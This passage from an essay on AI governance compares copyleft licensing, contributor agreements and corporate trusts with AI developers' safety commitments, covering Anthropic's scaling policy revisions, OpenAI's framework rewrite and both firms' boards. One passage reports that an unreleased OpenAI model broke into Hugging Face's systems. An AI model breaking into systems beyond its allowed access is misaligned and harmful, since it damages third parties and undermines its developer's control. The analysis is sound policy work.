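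Companies often avoid this with a contributor agreement. Before accepting a repair, they ask its author to transfer the copyright or to grant a licence broad enough for the company to distribute the work on any terms. A single owner can sue without the difficulties that defeated Hellwig and can fix a badly drafted licence. But the agreement also lets the company change the licence terms without the consent it would otherwise need from contributors.

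The power can be limited. When the Free Software Foundation takes over a contributor's copyright, it promises in return to keep distributing the work on free terms. A contributor to a company's project could ask for the same promise, but few have the bargaining power to get it.

### MongoDB and HashiCorp

MongoDB released its database under the Affero GPL and required contributors to sign an agreement. The licence required cloud companies that sold the database as an online service to share their changes to it, but not the other software they used to run the service. In October 2018 MongoDB moved all new releases, including later fixes to old versions, to a licence it had written, the Server Side Public License. Anyone offering the database as a service now had to publish the code for the whole service, including the software for monitoring, backup and hosting.

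This is formally a stricter copyleft duty, but it did not apply to MongoDB's own cloud service, because the owner of the code needs no permission to use it. MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative, which keeps a widely accepted list of open source licences, to approve the new licence, then withdrew the request in 2019. Several Linux distributors stopped including the database.

HashiCorp used to release Terraform, its tool for setting up cloud computing, under the Mozilla Public License, a milder form of copyleft that applies file by file. In August 2023 it moved future versions to the Business Source License, which forbids using the software to compete with HashiCorp. Each of these versions switches to the Mozilla licence after four years.

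Some of those competitors and other users copied the last version released under the old licence and continued it as a separate project, called a fork. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software projects, took on the fork in September 2023 under the name OpenTofu, and the first stable release came out in January 2024. OpenTofu's contributors keep their copyrights, so no single company could change the licence as HashiCorp did.

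Copyleft therefore protected everything HashiCorp had already released but gave users no claim on its future work. The fork also needed companies willing to pay engineers because their own businesses depended on the tool. Safety promises leave the public nothing similar to copy. If a developer stops promising to test its models, nobody else can carry on testing them under the old promise. A drafter has to write protection against later changes into the contract, for example by keeping the old terms in force for every model the developer began under them.

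### Terms that nobody can change

Linux has no contributor agreement, and thousands of people and companies own parts of it, so Torvalds could not move it to another licence on his own. He would need the consent of every owner, including the heirs of those who have died, or programmers would have to rewrite the code of anyone who refused or could not be found.

Smaller projects have changed their licences, though it took a lot of work. In 2017 OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, wrote to about 400 contributors asking them to agree to replace its awkward licence. It changed the licence of its development code at the end of 2018.

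The same obstacle blocks improvements. When Linux developers wanted to give violators a grace period in 2017, each could offer it only for their own code. A safety contract that needed thousands of signatures for any change would be just as hard to fix, and its tests would go out of date much faster than the GPL has.

The words "or any later version" offer a way around this by letting recipients use a program under newer versions of the GPL. The Free Software Foundation writes those versions, so it can offer new terms for thousands of programs without asking their owners. Section 9 of version 2 says new versions will be "similar in spirit" to the present one, though a court might struggle to enforce that.

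Wikipedia published its articles under the Free Software Foundation's licence for manuals, with a later-version clause. Its volunteers wanted to switch to a Creative Commons licence so that they could exchange text with other projects. In November 2008 the Foundation published a new version of its licence that let wikis make the switch until August 2009. About three-quarters of the contributors who voted supported the move, and nobody had to trace who had made each of the millions of edits.

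Anyone using the clause has to trust the Foundation and whoever runs it in future. Torvalds did not want to, and in 2000 he made clear that Linux as a whole was under version 2 only. Version 3 of the GPL offers a compromise by letting a program's owner name a proxy, a person or organisation that decides whether a later version will apply. A safety contract could similarly let an outside body propose updates and another party decide whether to accept them.

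### Whether users can strip out an added restriction

An owner can also keep a copyleft licence and add a restriction to it. In May 2018, Neo4j, another database company, released a version of its product under the text of the Affero GPL plus the Commons Clause, which prohibits selling the software. Six months later it stopped offering new versions of that product on open terms.

PureThink, a consulting firm and former Neo4j partner, removed the Commons Clause from its copy. The Free Software Foundation explains that the firm relied on section 7 of the Affero GPL. Under that section, anyone who receives a program covered by the licence with a further restriction attached "may remove that term". Neo4j sued in federal court in California.

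The judge sided with Neo4j in 2021. According to the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, he reasoned that "you" in the licence means the person receiving the software, so sections 7 and 10 stop recipients, but not the owner, from adding restrictions. He thought a different reading would interfere with Neo4j's exclusive right to license its own work as it chose.

The Software Freedom Conservancy argues that Neo4j chose to adopt the whole text of the Affero GPL, including the right to remove restrictions, and that the courts should not rescue it from a poor choice. Neo4j could have written its own licence to ban resale. The Conservancy's view seems the better reading of section 7, because the removal right would otherwise have no effect when the copyright owner adds the restriction.

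In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order against PureThink, but Software Freedom Conservancy's *Bad Early Court Decision for AGPLv3 Has Not Yet Been Appealed* notes that the order was only a preliminary injunction. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy, the question about removing restrictions dropped out of the case for a time, then returned, and the parties still listed it as disputed in 2023. In 2024, after a trial, the judge ordered the defendants to pay $597,000. They appealed again, and Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) supports their reading of the licence. That appeal was pending in January 2025, and no decision appears to have been reported since.

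A safety commitment can avoid the argument about "you" by stating that the ban on weakening its terms applies to the company that wrote them.

### Fewer projects choosing copyleft

Copyleft has also become less common without anyone changing a licence. WhiteSource, a company that checks software for licence problems, found that copyleft licences covered 59% of the open source components in its database in 2012 and 33% in 2019. The rest used permissive licences, which let a company put the code into a closed product without sharing its source code.

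These figures count a tiny website add-on and Linux as one component each, so they exaggerate copyleft's decline in importance. The spread of small JavaScript packages, which mostly use permissive licences, probably explains much of the change. Many programmers also wanted companies to adopt their code, and some companies have policies against copyleft. Every old GPL program kept its terms, but the industry built more of its new software on code under other licences.

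An AI developer could do the same with a safety commitment. It could honour a contract covering one family of models while moving its best researchers and computers to another family, or to a new subsidiary that never signed. A commitment should therefore cover whatever the developer and its affiliates build, rather than named products.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic announced much the same procedure in 2023. The trust elects most of the directors, but the policy does not require the trust's consent to changes.

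The 2023 version of Anthropic's scaling policy said that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. PC Gamer quoted this sentence when the promise was removed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models until safeguards made the risks acceptable.

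Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead sets out plans that the company will follow whatever its rivals do, and moves the stricter safeguards into industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither promise applies if some competitors are close and at least one lacks strong safety measures, which is perhaps the most likely case.

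The change was more gradual than it looked. A narrow exception for rivals' behaviour became the normal rule over 29 months, and GovAI describes how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although it would then have had to press the US government to act. In the 2026 version the stronger safeguards apply only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

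Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. In April it added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises do not cover. This creates no duty to pause, because the company was already free to do so.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development itself infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted it to slow down. The pause is good evidence that the company's leaders care about the risks. But nobody outside the company could have required it, and nobody can require the company to continue it.

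### Smaller revisions

Some of Anthropic's less noticed changes are easier to assess because the company explained them one at a time. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard in ASL-3, a set of stronger safeguards for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new text extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against theft by its most skilled employees.

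Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many users getting round a model's safeguards rather than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but it made the change on 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or had found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

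Other changes have tightened the policy. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the trust. The July revision tightened one requirement and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose when it removes material from a published report, but it guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

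### OpenAI's rules and its mission

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version stopped distinguishing low from medium risk. It also stopped tracking models' ability to persuade, where recent models had already reached medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

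The same revision added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections (Digital Watch, *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*). Fortune (2025) took this to include models that present a "critical risk". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

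In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its whole safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it did so because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for computer attacks and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

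The 2025 version had said that OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company was revising its strictest rule just as that rule first began to matter. It kept some of its most advanced training paused at the time, so it was not simply escaping the duty, and a real incident is a good reason to reconsider a policy. But an outsider who wanted the old rule applied had no way to enforce it.

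OpenAI also shortened the mission it reports to the US tax authorities. Its *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) describes the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The mission in its *Form 990 (2024)* (2025) is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety or financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, linked the change to OpenAI's transformation into a business. In Fortune (2026), he pointed to $6.6 billion of funding from late 2024 that would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured, and concluded that the company was putting profit ahead of safety.

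The deletion is weaker evidence than it first appears. The new wording is close to the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which the company had used for years alongside the older tax-form wording. OpenAI's 2025 framework also opens with that mission and adds a commitment to develop its systems safely. In addition, a summary on a tax form does not amend a nonprofit's governing documents. Still, OpenAI could have kept "safely" but left it out, and no outsider had to approve the new text.

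### Leaving public benefit status

A company can also drop the corporate form that protects its mission. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, started as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's. It ended that status by May 2024, while Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was pending in state court. The change attracted little attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

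A Delaware public benefit corporation used to need the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding voting shares to give up that status. A 2020 reform removed this rule, so the board's proposal now needs only the ordinary majority for changing a charter, more than half the outstanding voting shares. The reform also made it easier to become a public benefit corporation, which had at first required 90% of the shares and later two-thirds. Companies are probably more willing to adopt a status that is easier to leave, and some large ones, such as Veeva, converted soon afterwards. But the lower threshold makes the status less useful as a commitment.

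The difference matters for a company with a controlling stockholder. The company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the ordinary rule applied, that company could approve a departure on its own once the board had proposed one, whereas under the old rule it would have needed another 16.6% of the votes. The board's role is therefore the more important protection at Anthropic, because the trust elects most of the directors.

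### The argument over revision

Developers have good reasons to want to revise their rules, since the first ones were guesses. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not require those safeguards, and that reaching the threshold would lead to further testing instead. The evidence can also stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

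Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI at first disliked the change, but concluded that it was better to be honest about the limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

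Critics answer that the old exception already allowed Anthropic to continue if a rival was reckless. Anthropic said in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. Using the exception would also have meant acting publicly and appealing to the government. GovAI expects a report admitting unacceptable risk to draw much less attention than a pause would have, although Anthropic's board and trust must now approve any such report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records that many outsiders consider the commitments broken, and that some no longer value AI companies' safety promises at all.

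Clauses that tie a company's commitments to what its rivals do can also trigger one another. If OpenAI may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, and Anthropic's stricter plans depend on what its competitors do, one careless company can lead all the others to loosen their rules while still following their published policies.

The developers are probably right that a company won't pause alone for long while others race ahead. That supports an exception for rivals' behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the developer should decide when it applies. GovAI also suggests promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

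### Telling an update from a retreat

A published policy can at least make changes visible. Anthropic posts most new versions of its policy with the changes marked. Since 2026 it has also kept a list of its safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot achieve it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed, so readers can check the results against what it originally promised. One goal, from February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards by 1 January 2027 that worked at least as well as all the outside testers it paid for discoveries. Anthropic reported completing it on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October.

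A record like this shows what changed, but the company can still make the change. A contract can require consent. By default, though, American law often lets the two parties to a contract alter a third party's rights until that person sues, relies on the promise or formally accepts it. English law has a similar rule. The organisations in Schedule B should therefore accept their rights in writing on the day the contract begins, and the text should say that the parties can't remove those rights without them:

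> (22) The Developer may add to its duties at any time by telling the organisations in Schedule B. (23) Nobody may weaken or remove a duty, or change Schedule B, unless a majority of those organisations agree in writing, or an arbitrator finds that the replacement protects the public at least as well. (24) The Developer will publish its proposal 90 days before the change takes effect, with the old and new wording side by side, its reasons and its evidence. (25) The old wording continues to apply to every model the Developer has already begun to train. (26) If another company releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, the Developer may ask an arbitrator to suspend a duty for up to six months. The Developer must show that the suspension would not increase the total danger to the public. (27) Paragraphs 1 to 26 bind the Developer's affiliates and anyone who takes over its models,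 and last for ten years even if the rest of this agreement ends sooner.

Suppose that by 2028 every new model breaks into all 20 of the Verifier's chosen programs, so the test no longer distinguishes between models. The developer proposes a harder test and supplies the scores as evidence. The organisations have good reason to agree, and if they refuse out of stubbornness, an arbitrator can approve the new test. Suppose the developer also proposes cutting the number of testers from ten to three because testing delays its products. Its evidence shows only the burden on the developer, so an arbitrator would have no basis for finding that three testers protect the public as well as ten.

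Paragraph 25 does for models what copyleft does for released copies, and it removes most of the benefit of rewriting a standard a week before a release. Paragraph 26 allows a suspension based on the developers' argument about rivals, but they must prove it to an arbitrator, and the suspension ends automatically. Paragraph 26 would still be hard to apply because an arbitrator can't easily measure the safeguards of a company outside the case and may have to rely on public reports.

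Developers would resist a ten-year term more than anything else in the list, since nobody can predict what AI will look like by then. A shorter term with a right of renewal would be easier to negotiate, but the developer could wait for it to expire. The parties could compromise on a fixed term that restarts whenever the developer accepts new money from the investor who asked for the commitment.

The simplest way to protect a commitment in a charter is to require more than a simple majority to change it. A Delaware company can restore the two-thirds rule in its charter, and the law then requires a two-thirds vote to remove it. The clause must also cover mergers and moves to another state, because a company could otherwise use either to adopt a new charter with a simple majority. Even a two-thirds rule is a weak barrier if the founders, employees and early investors together hold more than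 two-thirds of the votes and all want the change. The rule works only if people with a non-financial stake in the mission hold enough votes to block a change.

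## Appointing a guardian: trusts, foundations and independent boards

A two-thirds rule protects a mission only if people who care about it hold enough of the votes. Most stockholders gain when a company drops an expensive promise, so some founders have given power over the company to a guardian, a body that has no financial stake in it and is meant to protect its mission. A guardian can be a trust, a charity or a group of directors.

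We trust judges partly because they earn the same whichever side wins, and the same principle applies to a guardian with no financial stake in the company. But having no stake removes only one reason for deciding badly. She may still not understand the business, or be unwilling to oppose managers she likes. If investors choose her, she will probably share their views, but if guardians choose their own successors, nobody can easily replace one who turns out to be idle or reckless.

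### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield used their ice cream company, Ben & Jerry's, to campaign for social causes. In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it for about $326 million under an unusual merger agreement that made it a subsidiary with its own board. Unilever could appoint only a minority of the directors, and the independent ones chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations, including the choice of chief executive.

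The two sides mostly avoided an open fight for two decades. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel once its local licence expired at the end of 2022. Several American states penalise companies that boycott Israel or its settlements. Fortune (2026) reports that seven states divested almost $1 billion in pension fund holdings. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told the magazine that the independent directors could do what they liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever".

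In June 2022 Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's board and sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, Avi Zinger, who could go on selling the ice cream in the occupied territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever treated the sale as an operational matter, while the board considered it a betrayal of the social mission. Both descriptions were reasonable, and the agreement didn't say which should prevail when a decision was operational and also affected the social mission.

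The board sued within a week. A federal judge in New York refused an injunction that August because he saw no irreparable harm, and the two sides settled in December on confidential terms that left the sale in place. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking its public statements about Gaza. Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence.

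Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. The merger agreement still applied to Ben & Jerry's, although the new owner had not negotiated it. Magnum could not simply dismiss the subsidiary's independent directors, but it soon announced a nine-year limit on directors' terms and said that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, was no longer eligible to serve.

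*OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (Fried, 2026) describes the independent board at Ben & Jerry's as an experiment that "ended in spectacular failure". That seems too harsh, since the arrangement gave the brand considerable freedom for about twenty years and Unilever had to sell a business to get round it. But the board lost on the decision it cared about most, because Unilever owned the assets. An AI developer that put a guardian in charge of "safety" and its managers in charge of "operations" would invite the same dispute, because releasing a model is both a safety decision and an operational one.

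### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had much more formal power. In 2023 the directors of the OpenAI nonprofit controlled the whole company, and investors had no board seats. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman lost his position as board chair and resigned from the company the same day.

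Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing and had rights to its technology, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go, according to Fortune. Many were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and would have lost that money if the company had collapsed. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new directors.

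Nobody had challenged the board's legal authority. It lost because its power over the company's charter did not extend to the staff and computing resources the company needed, and both could go elsewhere. The board had also told the staff almost nothing about its reasons and had no permanent successor ready.

The evidence is mixed on whether the dismissal was a safety decision, as it is often described. Fortune says safety concerns reportedly played some part. A law firm's review for the new board, published in March 2024, found that the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, which Stokel-Walker also notes, and not out of concern about product safety or security. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that year that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information, including about the company's safety processes, and that she had learned of ChatGPT's release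 from Twitter. If she was right, the guardians were trying to get the information they needed to do their job.

Dismissing a chief executive is also a very large first step for a guardian. The board had no intermediate measure it could use quickly and in public, such as postponing one release for a month, which few employees would have threatened to resign over.

### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

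Besides its power over the company's directors, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has gained a more limited power over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take precautions, including halting a release that the company's own rules would allow. The terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware protect this power. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

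Most of the other Foundation directors sit on both boards, so if the Foundation considered replacing the company's directors for neglecting safety, they would be voting on whether to replace themselves and judging decisions they had already approved as company directors. However, attending the company's meetings also makes them more likely to learn about new products before the public does.

The Foundation's stake in the company is a bigger departure from the idea of a guardian. By December 2026 its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion. If halting a release reduced the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose more than $8 billion. Its directors wouldn't lose this money personally, but the Foundation would have less to spend on its charitable work. They could sincerely decide that $8 billion for medical research would do more good than a month's delay.

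A foundation with a large stake can still be an effective owner. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through shares with extra votes, disagreed with the company's board over the pace of change. It had replaced most of the directors by mid-November. But the foundation wanted the company to compete harder, which also served its own financial interest, so this is little evidence of whether a foundation would push a company to slow down.

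### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic tried to separate control of the company from financial interest in it more completely. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust's arrangements are designed to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus divides the rights among five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
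|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
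| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share in practice decides the other three. One of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may have an entirely free choice over only three, which is not a majority. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock (14.6% and 13.4%), all in Class N, which carries no general vote. Their contracts as suppliers and lenders give them other ways to apply pressure, but Zinner found no evidence that they had used the contracts for this.

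If the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes mirror the public's, as Lichtenberg explains. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, without any formal vote. Anthropic has given its staff a vote on a few matters, but only while they stay at the company.

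Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. Both can be true if the trust acts through the directors it elects. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). A warning helps only if the trust has directors in place who can act on it.

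### Who has served, and which seats stayed empty

The trust started in 2023 with five trustees. Jason Matheny led the RAND research institute, and Paul Christiano was a prominent researcher on keeping AI systems under human control. Kanika Bahl and Neil "Buddy" Shah ran global health charities, and Zach Robinson came from the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use evidence to do the most good. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, leaving three trustees until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in mid-2025.

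Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee, but he was no longer on Lichtenberg's list in October. By then the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month. The fifth place was vacant, and Shah was the only one of the original five still serving.

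Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees built a career in AI safety research, and nobody with Christiano's background has joined since he left. The prospectus still describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields. A defender could say that trustees mainly choose directors, a job that benefits from experience of large institutions, and that they can hire technical advisers. That defence is fair only if the trust does hire them.

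The vacancies on Anthropic's board matter more. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust's right to elect directors would grow in stages, partly as the company raised money. By November 2024 the trust had the right to elect three of the five directors but had filled only one seat, with the software executive Jay Kreps. The trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. In 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April. Its appointees then held four of the seven seats, nearly a year and a half after it first gained the right to elect a majority.

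Kreps resigned on 22 May, ending the majority after 38 days. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. If they tied, the chief executive, one of the stockholder-elected directors, cast the deciding vote, as loops explains. The trust had still not filled the seat on 7 October, less than three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus.

There may be ordinary reasons for the delays. A suitable director has to understand the technology and have no conflict of interest, and AI companies now compete or do business with most of the firms that such people run. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict. But an empty seat has the same effect whatever the reason, and nothing in the trust's public record suggests that anyone could have made the trustees act faster.

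The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Notice gives the managers whom the trustees oversee a chance to comment privately on every new trustee, though it gives Amodei no veto.

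### How stockholders could change or end the trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees can agree on a change with either the company's board or its stockholders, or a large majority of stockholders can make a change alone. The last route is a "failsafe" that the company said it needed because the trust was an experiment. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

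For three years the public could not read the trust agreement containing the exact rules. Anthropic then filed it with the prospectus, as Rijo noted. Press reports put the required majority at 85% of the voting power. How hard that is to reach depends on which votes count.

Suppose the 85% threshold means 85% of all the votes on general matters. The founders' single share has 50.1% of those votes, so nobody can reach 85% without the founders. If the founders want the change, they need 34.9 of the other 49.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the remaining votes.

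This figure ignores the founders' ordinary shares, which Lichtenberg puts at about 240 million each, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. He also reports that a fund of 846.8 million Class N shares is about 5% of the company, which implies around 17 billion shares overall. That fund, Amazon and Google together hold about a third of the company in non-voting stock, leaving at most about 11.4 billion ordinary shares. The founders would then own nearly 15% of the ordinary shares. If they all voted for the change, it would need the support of about 65% of the remaining ordinary shares. This estimate is rough. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charitable stockholders under permanent proxies, which would lower the 65% slightly.

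If the 85% counted only ordinary shares, the founders would hold slightly less than the 15% needed to block a change, and a single large ally could make up the difference. Employees could also affect the outcome if Class E votes count on this question, as Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggests.

Under the first set of assumptions, the trust is least secure while the founders are still at the company. Once their special share lapses, only ordinary stockholders would have general votes, and gathering 85% of those votes would be very hard because many small investors never vote. According to KSL, Anthropic's board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so stockholders could replace only some of their own directors each year. The trust would then elect most of the board, with little prospect of anyone overruling it.

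In October 2026, loops found that the charter had no provision for stockholders to override the trust, and that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the approval of the trust and several classes of stockholders. An earlier version required at least three-quarters of the directors to support any change to the charter's provisions on the trust. Stockholders who wanted to weaken the trust by a vote would therefore have to do so through the separate trust agreement.

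The prospectus also covers what happens if the special share ceases to exist or passes to the wrong holder. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This is a modest safeguard, because those provisions leave much to the directors' judgement.

### Whether investors should be able to overrule a guardian

Fried objects to "mission" directors because they may own little or no stock, answer to no investor, and can sacrifice profits for humanity's sake without clearly benefiting it. He thinks they pose a greater risk at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Fried and Reiter argued in 2026 that such guardians can harm both the investors and the mission, and that Anthropic's design is workable because investors can override the trust.

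The first part of the argument is that independent directors may not be held accountable for their mistakes. A director who owns shares loses money when she makes a bad decision, and stockholders can vote her out. Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost nothing when American pension funds sold Unilever's shares, and Unilever could not dismiss them. A mission such as benefiting humanity makes directors even harder to hold accountable, because almost any decision is arguably consistent with it.

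Guardians can also damage their own mission. Unilever responded to the 2021 decision in a way that kept the ice cream on sale in the territories and weakened the board. Fortune notes that the dismissal at OpenAI ended with the safety-focused directors leaving the board. Investors who fear that a guardian might destroy their investment may also demand higher returns or refuse to invest. An override reassures them by limiting what the guardian can do, so the company can raise money while the guardian keeps its everyday powers.

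Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that monitored AI companies' safety practices, had the opposite concern. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If he is right, trustees may avoid using their power for fear of losing it, and the trust could look independent for years only because it never tried to stop anything.

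The two sides mostly agree about how an override works, but they disagree about whether trustees or investors are more likely to be wrong, and so about how hard the override should be to use. If a simple majority could override the trust, it would be little more than an adviser. If the override needed every vote, the trustees would be almost as hard to remove as Ben & Jerry's directors were meant to be. An 85% requirement has an effect much closer to requiring every vote, at least if stockholders are divided.

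The stock market listing also changed who can use the override. Fried published his article in July 2026, before Anthropic issued the founders' special share. If the 85% includes that share, even a unanimous vote of outside investors cannot overrule the trust, and the protection Fried values now depends on the founders. Stein-Perlman worried about stockholders in general, but the founders would then have to agree to any override, and they include the chief executive and president, whom the trust's directors supervise.

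Suppose the trust's directors wanted to dismiss the chief executive for releasing a dangerous model. The other founders would probably take his side, and many investors would too, since the dismissal would interrupt a profitable business. Together they might well collect the remaining votes. The vote would take weeks, though, because a listed company has to notify its stockholders and explain the proposal. The trust's directors could act at once, but would then have to survive a revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced.

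The founders might instead support the trust, since they wrote the mission themselves and have promised to give away 80% of their equity. The special share would then protect the trust against outside investors better than almost any clause in the trust agreement, but the trust adds least when the founders already agree with it.

### What copyleft's guardians can do

The Free Software Foundation resembles Anthropic's trust in some ways. It is a charity with no financial interest in the companies that use the GPL, and a small group chooses both its own members and the foundation's directors. But its power is much narrower, because it can't dismiss anyone at Bolt or tell Bolt what to sell.

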